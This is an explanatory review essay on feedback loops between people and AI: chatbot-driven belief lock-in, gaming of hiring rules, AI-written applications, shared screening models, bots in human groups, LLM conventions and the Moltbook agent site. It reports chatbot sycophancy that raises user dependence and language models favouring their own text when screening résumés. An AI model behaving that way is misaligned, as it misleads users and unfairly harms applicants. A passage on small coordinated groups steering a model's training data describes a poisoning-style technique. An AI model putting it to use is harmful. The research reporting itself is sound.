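The loop gain for old evidence is the number of users multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user and the weight each user gives the AI. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the gain is 4. If each user starts with one unit of evidence, the AI counts 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each user then counts 20 × 0.2 = 4 units from the AI. On the next trip the AI treats those 4 units as new evidence, and each user gets back 16. New measurements still arrive, but they count for less and less relative to the repeated early ones. If both weights are 0.05, the gain is 0.25, so the repetitions fade and everyone approaches the truth.

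Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the users' beliefs almost certainly never converge on the correct value, though the error may be small. With 100 users and unbiased measurements, the early evidence that dominates would already average out fairly close to the correct value. The danger is greater if the early evidence is biased, as in the face experiment, because later measurements can't correct it.

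The model also assumes that users never realise the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, could counteract lock-in. They add that people may trust a very large group less, so the product does not necessarily grow with the number of users.

They then simulated the loop with 100 agents built on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same language model with access to all their opinions. On every topic, the agents converged on a view near one end of the range. This shows that the process can occur in written exchanges as well as in equations. But no people took part, the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and agents that share a model might converge for reasons largely unrelated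 to the loop.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 people over roughly a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, focused on those about morality, politics or religion, and measured variety by how closely related the concepts were. They reasoned that if models learn from users and then influence them, variety should start to fall faster whenever the site switched to a version trained on newer human data.

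On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. The overall trends were mixed, with variety falling among messages to GPT-4 but rising among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the result didn't come from a change in who was using the site. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

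Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. For example, a new version might be better at some tasks and so lead people to ask about a narrower set of topics, even if it had learned nothing from recent users. An update that added no new human data would make a useful comparison. The measure also covers what people write about, not what they believe, so two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate may raise the same concepts.

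A chatbot can also confirm each person's beliefs separately. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering, agreeable answers increase people's trust in a chatbot and their dependence on it. In the lock-in model, more trust means a higher gain. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone would not bring its users to a single belief. They could remain as divided as before, each more certain of their own view, and a measure of the variety of their beliefs would show no change.

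## Hiring and peer review when both sides use AI

Job applicants change what they write on purpose, whereas most people who pick up a chatbot's words do so without noticing. Applicants find out which qualities employers reward and display more of them, which makes those qualities a poorer guide to who would do the job well. Employers then look for something else, and applicants adapt again. Fybish and Susnjak class this as an adversarial feedback loop, one form of performative prediction.

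### Paying to cross a threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A player called Contestant sees the rule and can change the features the rule uses, but does so only if the change costs less than being accepted is worth. Jury wants to accept the people who qualified before they changed anything. For example, a school might learn that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

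Suppose an employer uses a test marked out of 100, and anyone who would score at least 50 without coaching can do the job. Coaching costs $100 for each extra point and makes nobody better at the job. An interview is worth $210 to every applicant, so each would pay for at most two points.

When the cutoff is 50, applicants with honest scores of 48 and 49 pay for coaching and pass. The employer notices that some recruits can't do the job and raises the cutoff to 51. Applicants at 49 still get in, and the employer raises it again, to 52. They would now need three extra points, and that much coaching costs more than the interview is worth, so only qualified people pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also uses cutoffs of 50 and 52 to show that a stricter published rule can restore perfect accuracy.

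The loop has settled, but qualified applicants at 50 and 51 now pay for an interview they used to get for nothing. The rule also works only if everyone faces the same costs. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) points out that gaming can be easier for one group than another. For example, an unqualified applicant who pays only $50 a point can get from 48 to 52, while a qualified one who pays $150 a point can't get from 50 to 52.

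Employers could keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues argue that this is unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from who gets accepted. They instead look for rules that account for gaming in advance, and prove that efficient methods for finding them exist under some assumptions about how hard gaming is. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

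All of this depends on scores being expensive to game. If an AI tool raised scores for $1 a point, every applicant could afford a perfect score, and no cutoff would separate the qualified from the rest.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A tailored cover letter can be useful to an employer even if the job involves no writing. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a signal works when it takes less effort for strong candidates than for weak ones. Strong candidates then put in more effort, so employers can learn something from the result.

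Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether AI had broken this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they addressed the particular job. They estimated each worker's effort from the time between opening the job post and applying.

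Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the signal worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and this held when the researchers compared proposals by the same person. Among workers who were hired, those who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to complete the job successfully. Improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26.

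By the middle of 2024, the equivalent cut was about $15. This understates the change, because proposals also varied more by then. The value of each extra point on the scale had fallen from about $9 to about $3. Better proposals no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job. Among workers who used the platform's own AI tool, those who spent less time on a proposal submitted more tailored text, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Employers also had far more to read, because the average job drew 63 applications, up from 29.

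Galdin and Silbert then modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more, and without informative proposals they had to compete on price. Their public profiles didn't help much, because ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

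The changes in who gets hired are therefore simulated, not observed. The simulation probably overstates how much hiring had changed by 2024, when employers still put some value on a tailored proposal. Winning bids on the site did fall by about 5 per cent, in line with the simulation, but this may be partly because AI made coding work cheaper to do. The language model that scored the proposals might also have rated machine-written ones too highly. On a small sample, however, Galdin and Silbert found that its scores differed from human readers' scores no more than two readers' scores differed from each other.

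There is also some evidence that help with writing can benefit applicants without misleading employers. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that automated help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that these results, from a similar setting, contradict the signalling account. Clearer writing may let an employer see ability that a badly written résumé would hide. If so, AI can make an application more informative about experience and less informative about effort.

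### Models that choose their own text

Employers can respond to the large number of applications by having a language model read them. The applicant's model is then writing for the employer's model, and both may be the same model.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person and chose the stronger.

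After adjusting for measures of writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference of 67 to 82 per cent, which is the gap between how often a model chose its own text and how often it chose the other. GPT-4o's figure was 82 per cent, so it chose its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one about 9 per cent. Xu and colleagues checked three models against human judges, and all three also tended to choose their own summaries when the judges preferred the human version.

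Results were mixed when the other summary came from a different model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12 to 16 percentage points, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own. An applicant may therefore benefit more from using any capable model than from choosing the right one.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four résumés from ten, half of which had summaries it had written. Those résumés were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Its size could be quite different in real hiring today, because differences in experience would often outweigh the summary and the study used older models.

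The advantage would also disappear if every applicant used the employer's model, but anyone who then went back to writing unaided would be at a disadvantage. Applicants might therefore keep using the model even if it made their résumés harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues warn of such a "lock-in" effect, in which the favoured style becomes entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce self-preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 61 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30 per cent. Letting two small models vote alongside the large one reduced GPT-4o's figure to 30 per cent. But two voters choosing at random would have reduced it to 41 per cent, because they would sometimes outvote the large model. Lower self-preference therefore does not by itself show that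 the panel chooses better candidates.

### When employers share a screening model

Employers could also weaken the signal by all reading it the same way. An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, in which two firms that share a more accurate ranking both end up with worse recruits.

Two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is outstanding. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm using its own judgement ranks the outstanding candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and last 25 per cent. A shared algorithm does better, at 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

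| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that each firm hires the outstanding candidate | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 40.6% each | 81.3% |
| One firm | 47.5% with the algorithm, 37.5% without | 85% |
| Both firms | 40% each | 80% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, they do slightly worse than when neither does. If the algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a second firm with its own ranking might have corrected the first firm's mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings and produces this result. They compare it to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

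The loss occurs only when the algorithm's advantage is modest. If it ranked the outstanding candidate first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent, one of the two firms would hire her 85 per cent of the time when both used it. Other theoretical work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss for one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it. A firm might, for instance, approach a good candidate whom its rivals are likely to overlook.

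A more common objection to monoculture is that it shuts some people out of every job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up can be the next firm's first choice. The paper also suggests combining many algorithms into one shared ranking, which could do at least as well as using them separately, though it may not be practical.

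That reply applies to firms that rank candidates until they fill their posts. Many employers instead use an algorithm to decide whose application a person will read, and in that case the same applicant can fail everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its algorithms recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications on average.

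Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none. If every application had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of failure, the figure would be about 0.02 per cent. Some of the gap may be because some applicants chose jobs that didn't suit them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, and each person got at least one recommendation. But an applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

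These systems were not language models, and the employers all bought them from one supplier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten suppliers by asking each model to choose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. It tested every model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in a preferred way.

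Post-training made the models better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job. It also made their decisions more alike, and the share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Some of this increase is to be expected from better judgement. Each comparison has a loser, so ten perfect models would all reject the weaker half of the candidates.

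The differences between groups are harder to defend. After post-training, the models were 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older candidates, and rates of consistent rejection ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups defined by age, race and gender. Age accounted for most of the gap. An older applicant who met this bias at one employer would therefore probably meet it again at others, even if those employers used different models.

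### Authors and reviewers

Peer review can develop the same loops. Xu and colleagues note that researchers may use language models to improve their manuscripts, while conferences and journals have begun to test models that help with reviewing. Writing a paper well used to take time, so reviewers could treat good writing as a rough sign of care. It is a weaker sign when a model can polish any paper in seconds. If a reviewer's model also scores text like its own more highly, authors have a further reason to use one. This effect could be larger or smaller than it is for résumés, because a review should depend far more on a paper's methods and results than on its summary.

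The greater danger may be that reviews of the same paper are no longer independent. Suppose each of three reviewers correctly judges whether a paper is sound 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If all three paste in the verdict of one model that is also right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, even though the editor sees three reviews that agree.

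Using different models would help only partly, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that models acting as judges may overrate other models for this reason. An author who has checked a proof with one model could submit an error that a reviewer's model is also likely to miss.

A conference that wants to limit AI reviews has to detect them. The detector that Hirshleifer and colleagues used on investment websites was right 98 per cent of the time in their test. Suppose a detector with that accuracy on both AI and human reviews checked 10,000 reviews, 500 of them written by AI. It would flag 490 of the AI reviews and 190 of the 9,500 human ones, so 28 per cent of the flagged reviews would be false positives.

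The same detector would flag 6.8 per cent of all reviews, and an organiser who knew its error rate could calculate the true share of 5 per cent. Reliably estimating how much AI text a conference receives is therefore much easier than proving that any one reviewer used AI. Once organisers impose penalties, reviewers have a reason to reword AI text until it passes, and the detector's old error rate no longer applies.

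### Acting together

A group that acts together can change what a model learns, while applicants and authors who respond separately have to adapt to the model as it is. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that users of music streaming services coordinate their behaviour to steer recommendations towards emerging artists. The users have no access to the model, but they produce the data it learns from.

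Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2023 how a small coordinated group can shift a learning system, because it needs to dominate only a small part of the data. Suppose a platform trains a model on 10,000 freelancers' profiles to predict who has a certain skill. Fifty of the freelancers, or 0.5 per cent, add the same unusual symbol to their profiles and list the skill. If only ten other profiles contain the symbol, 50 of the 60 profiles with the symbol are linked to the skill, so a model that fits the data closely will learn to treat the symbol as evidence of the skill. If the group had chosen a phrase that 2,000 other people already used, it would have had almost no effect.

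In general, if the group is a share α of the population and a share ξ of everyone else already uses the marker, the group forms a majority of those who use it when

α > (1 − α)ξ.

The rarer the marker, the smaller the group can be. But a very rare marker is easier for the platform to find and remove, and a model that doesn't fit rare patterns won't learn it. The group must also be able to influence the training data, which applicants can't do if the employer never retrains its model. The condition doesn't depend on the group's aims, so a few dozen fraudsters could use the same method as a few dozen musicians.

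## Groups in which people and AI agents act together

A few programs can change how a group of people behaves by joining it, just as a few dozen freelancers can change how a model behaves by coordinating what they write. Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested this with a colouring game in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each on a network of 20 linked positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could switch at any time, but saw only their direct neighbours' colours. The group won if no two linked players had the same colour within five minutes, and everyone earned more the sooner that happened.

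In 180 of the games, three simple programs, or bots, took the places of three people without the others knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot checked whether it had the colour that was least common among its neighbours, and switched if it didn't. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time.

### Why a little noise frees a stuck group

People playing without bots solved 20 of 30 games, in a median time of 232.4 seconds. They often got stuck even though everyone was playing sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are linked and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whatever colour either of them picks will match a neighbour's. If Ann's orange neighbour turned purple, Ann could turn orange and end the conflict. But that neighbour has no conflict, so she has no reason to change.

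A bot in the neighbour's position that sometimes picks at random will eventually make the change. This may create a new conflict elsewhere, but the players there can often resolve it. When bots held the three positions with the most links and picked at random 10 per cent of the time, groups solved 17 of 20 games, in a median time of 103.1 seconds.

The paper's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the share of games solved with each kind of bot. People alone solved 67 per cent of their games.

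| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Fewest links | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Random | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Groups with bots did worse than groups of people alone in seven of the nine combinations, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The 85 per cent result was the only significant improvement, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for how hard each network was to solve.

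The amount of noise matters because the other players need time to adjust. A bot with 10 per cent noise randomly changes colour about every 22 seconds, since a third of its random picks are the colour it already has. With 30 per cent noise, it randomly changes colour every 7.5 seconds, and its neighbours keep having to repair the damage.

A bot's position in the network matters because a bot with many links affects more people, but the evidence for this is weaker. Groups whose bots had 30 per cent noise and the fewest links had an even shorter median time, 70.6 seconds, though they failed in six of 20 games. Luck may have played a part, because the networks had from 6 to 13,824 possible solutions.

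The bots also changed how people played. With noiseless bots in central positions, people made fewer unusual choices and stayed stuck longer. Bots with 10 per cent noise made central players more experimental and players at the edge steadier, and people resolved conflicts sooner, even when neither was linked to a bot. But players were less satisfied with noisy neighbours, so a manager who removed the agents that staff complained about might remove the useful ones.

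### Bots that help or harm cooperation

Cooperation is harder when people can gain by letting others do the work than in the colouring game, where everyone wants the same outcome. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied this problem with 1,024 people in 64 networks. In groups where bots intervened in people's choice of partners using only local information, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, whereas it usually declines in such games. The other bot strategies they tested did less well.

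Assistance can also damage cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate over several rounds. Automatic steering assistance made drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect persisted after the researchers switched the assistance off. Testing the drivers' coordination only while the assistance was on would not have revealed this lasting effect.

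People may also cooperate less with a helpful agent once they know it is a machine. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers varied whether the partner was a bot and whether participants believed it was one. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned they were playing a bot. Yasseri and colleagues report a wider "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with machines and feel less guilty about exploiting them.

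Shirado and Christakis labelled the bots in 20 further colouring games and found no clear harm to performance, perhaps because nobody could profit by exploiting a bot in that game. But the typical solution time rose from 103.1 to 153.4 seconds, and 20 games are too few to rule out a real slowdown. Some players also changed tactics in opposite ways. One player concentrated on cooperating with the humans, while another kept switching colours to give the bots more room to find a solution.

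Hiding that the agents are machines would preserve some of their benefits, but it would deceive the people who work with them. Rewards and punishments may be a better option, since Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which these reduced people's bias against partners they assumed were machines.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can do more than follow a fixed rule, so a group of them may develop habits that nobody programmed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents built on the same model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention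 a wider group.

With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed in about as many rounds. No agent led the process. An agent almost always kept a letter that had just matched and usually dropped one that hadn't, so a letter with a small early lead produced more matches and more agents adopted it.

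Some letters won more often than others. This happened even when agents with no history showed no clear preference. In one test with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time at first, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A difference emerged by the third interaction:

- An agent that had played M and seen Q, then played Q and seen M, chose M 85 per cent of the time.
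- An agent with the same history but with the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

An impartial agent would have treated these histories alike. The agent chose M 56 per cent of the time, averaged over the likely histories, and repeated interactions turned this preference into a convention.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. More precisely, each agent had a bias that appeared only after certain experiences. An auditor could find it by testing one agent with every possible history, but this soon becomes impractical. Five interactions have 1,024 possible histories with two letters and 10 billion with ten.

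The researchers then tested how easily a convention could be overturned. They started with groups that all used one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. A letter that tended to win from a fresh start was harder to dislodge. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

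In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The differences between models are less certain than they appear from the percentages, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions instead of five, and an agent with a shorter memory forgets the old convention sooner.

These groups contained no people. Ashery and colleagues proposed studying mixed groups next, and in 2026 Yasseri and colleagues still wrote that the dynamics of mixed populations need direct study. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among their human teammates, and a simulation that suggested political bots could make opinions on a social network more polarised. Neither study shows how many agents it would take to change a convention that people share.

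### Markets for predicting replications

Researchers have tested people and programs separately and together in prediction markets. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) asked traders to predict whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Traders bought contracts on each outcome, and the researchers treated a final price of 70 cents for "will replicate" as a 70 per cent chance of replication.

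The agents were not language models. The researchers had trained them on the results of 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each study, such as its statistics and where it was published. The human traders were researchers in the relevant fields, who could read the full papers. In April 2023 they traded on 30 studies, with each market open for 12 hours. Fifteen of these studies, in economics, sociology and psychology, had all three kinds of market:

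| Traders | Correct predictions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 9 of 15 | 0.44 |
| Agents alone | 8 of 15 | 0.48 |
| People and agents | 7 of 15 | 0.45 |

The error is the distance between the final price and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failed one as 0. A market that always ended at 50 cents would have an error of 0.50. The count of correct predictions uses the final prices, one of which contradicts the prediction printed beside it in the paper.

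The results don't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed the others. In psychology, people alone had an average error of 0.38, against 0.52 for the hybrid markets. The hybrids did have the lowest error in sociology. In political science they beat the agents, but there was no market of people alone to compare them with. With five studies in each field, one surprising result can change the ranking.

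The agents added little information. They predicted success for all 30 studies, at prices between 61 and 76 cents. People alone correctly expected four of the 15 studies to fail, and the hybrid market got all four wrong. People alone priced one psychology study that failed to replicate at 17 cents, but the hybrid market priced it at 57 cents. The hybrid market corrected only two of the people's mistakes. The agents' optimism probably raised prices, though differences between the people trading in each market could also have contributed. Some participants said they had followed price trends, which could have strengthened this effect.

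### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) gives its tagline as "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe". Agents post, comment and vote. Their owners can run them with OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to check the site.

People could influence what was posted on the site in several ways, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the interaction loop. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent.

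Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. An agent that posts only on a schedule should post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt it at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3, although both average four hours. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

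Li also traced six topics that attracted public attention, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions to agents.

This is a good reason to doubt that the most dramatic posts arose spontaneously, but the percentages are less reliable, because a program that replies whenever something new appears will post irregularly, and a person can schedule posts at regular intervals. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. In one analysis, human-influenced accounts returned first. In another, autonomous accounts surged after the restart, which Li attributes to scheduled agents returning first.

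Li also argues that posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism depended on people, because these topics' share of posts fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9 after the shutdown. But use of "my human", which Li attributes to the site, fell even more, by a factor of 3.9.

Even a direct test of whether an account is run by an AI can give the wrong result. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, including some long ones within milliseconds of each other. This timing strongly suggests automation, but Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing a check meant to confirm that it was an AI.

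People also influence agents after they stop prompting them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent can post on its own schedule while playing a role that a person wrote. *Form Without Function* (2026) separates the effects of instructions from those of the models by looking at what happened when instructions changed. Posting volume and spam shifted quickly, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that the tone and vocabulary came from the models. Owners can work against this sameness, and *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study, examines how they keep their agents' posts novel.

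Studies disagree about how much the agents influenced each other. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their assigned personalities, whereas *Form Without Function* found that votes carried little signal. *MoltNet* also found that early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts attracted more replies, but that most of those replies were neutral. Both findings can be true if hostility increases conflict from a low level.

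Li's results suggest that influence faded quickly within conversations. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the opening post's characteristics had a half-life of 0.58 replies, so about 30 per cent remained after one reply, compared with about 38 per cent in threads started by autonomous accounts. A loop gain this far below 1 would not sustain a mass movement among the agents.

The reaction outside the site was much stronger. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", and a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800 per cent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that the excitement rested on the assumption that the agents were engaging in something like social interaction,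 and suggests that much of their activity may have been a thin imitation of it.

The attention gave owners a reason to prompt their agents for more dramatic posts, which would have drawn more attention. This loop would run mainly through people, with the agents supplying text. The loop is plausible, but Li's data cover activity on the site, not the owners' motives.

### When mixing helps

A mixed group can outperform its human members and still be a poor choice if the AI would do better alone. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. These mixed groups tended to do well at creating content and badly at making decisions.

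A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's estimates have a mean squared error of 1, and an agent's typical error is *s* times as large as the person's. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of

(1 + *s*² + 2ρ*s*)/4.

Suppose a person averages their estimate equally with an agent's, and the agent's errors are typically 1.5 times as large. If their errors are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the average is 0.81 times the person's own, so even a less accurate agent helps. If the correlation is 0.5, the ratio is 1.19, and the person would do better alone. To help, an agent therefore has to be reasonably accurate and make different errors from the person's.

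People's reactions to the agent can change the correlation between their errors and the agent's. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people's first answers moved towards the network's over time. A team could start with independent errors and lose that advantage as its members learned from the agent, even if the agent never changed. Recording people's estimates before they see the agent's would help, but only until they learned to anticipate the agent's estimates.

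Adding randomness would not restore the lost diversity. Random moves helped in the colouring game because players could see the resulting conflicts, and the game ended as soon as no conflicts were left. Traders in a replication market can't check the answer before the market closes, so random trades would only add error to the price.

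## Why safe components can form an unsafe institution

Testing a person and an AI agent separately can't show how accurate their joint estimate will be, because that also depends on how their errors are related. Banks, hospitals and government departments have the same problem on a larger scale. They can test every model and check every internal control, but their safety also depends on how people, models and rules affect one another.

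### What a component test leaves out

Engineers test a component by choosing inputs and checking how it responds. In use, many of its inputs come from other components, which are responding to it in turn. This feedback loop may produce inputs that nobody tested. Even if every component responds correctly by its own standard, together they may produce a result nobody wanted.

An example with invented numbers shows how prudent rules can combine badly. Four funds hold shares in the same company, priced at $100 each. Each fund has a loss limit, a price at which it must sell its whole holding. There are few buyers, so each fund's sale lowers the price by $4. Bad news then lowers the price to $97.

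| Event | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | $100 | $97 |
| Fund A sells (limit $97) | $97 | $93 |
| Fund B sells (limit $94) | $93 | $89 |
| Fund C sells (limit $91) | $89 | $85 |
| Fund D sells (limit $88) | $85 | $81 |

The news lowered the price by $3, and the forced sales lowered it by another $16. If fund D sold steadily as the price fell from $85 to $81, it got an average of $83 a share and lost $17 a share, although its limit was supposed to keep the loss to about $12. If all four funds had kept their shares, each would have lost only $3 a share.

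Each fund's program would pass a test on any sequence of prices, because it sells at its limit and not before. A stress test with a $3 fall would show only fund A selling. These tests miss the crash because the tester sets the prices, but in the market the funds' own sales move them. Removing the limits isn't an obvious solution, since much worse news could ruin a fund without one.

The crash happens because each sale lowers the price by more than the gap between one fund's limit and the next. If each sale lowered the price by only $2, fund A's sale would take it to $95 and fund B would keep its shares.

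Even if every component passes its tests, nobody can conclude that the institution is safe without knowing how the components are connected. It does not follow that most institutions are unstable. Component tests are still useful because they can find faults, such as a program that sells at the wrong price.

The same gap exists outside finance. Lerman uses the term "functional misalignment" for a mismatch between what an algorithm optimises and what people want from it. A recommender may predict clicks accurately, but clicks tend to reflect quick emotional reactions more than considered preferences. If angry posts get more attention, people write more of them, and hostility can spread even though the recommender is working as designed. This mechanism is a proposed explanation for problems such as polarisation, but researchers still dispute how much social media contributes to them. Yasseri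 and colleagues mention a simpler case on Wikipedia, where automated editing programs kept conflicting with each other.

### When testing the parts is enough

Component tests are a better guide when the parts affect one another only weakly. However, many weak links can add up. Suppose each group of traders keeps half of its own deviation from one round to the next and adds a tenth of every other group's. Any two groups have a joint gain of 0.6, so even testing them in pairs would reveal no problem. With *n* groups, the gain is

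0.5 + 0.1(*n* − 1).

Five groups have a gain of 0.9 and settle, while seven have a gain of 1.1 and run away.

Slow change also helps, because test results stay relevant for longer. A hospital that changes its referral rules once a year can test the new arrangement before the next change. A trading firm has less chance to do this if its competitors change their programs every day.

Diversity helps if the parts respond differently to the same event. The four funds had different limits, but the limits only determined the order in which the funds sold. An investor willing to buy all of fund A's shares at $97 would have prevented the crash.

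These conditions may hold on ordinary days but fail in a crisis. Before the Flash Crash, for example, waiting orders dwindled. A test of the whole market on a calm day could therefore underestimate how strongly its parts affect one another.

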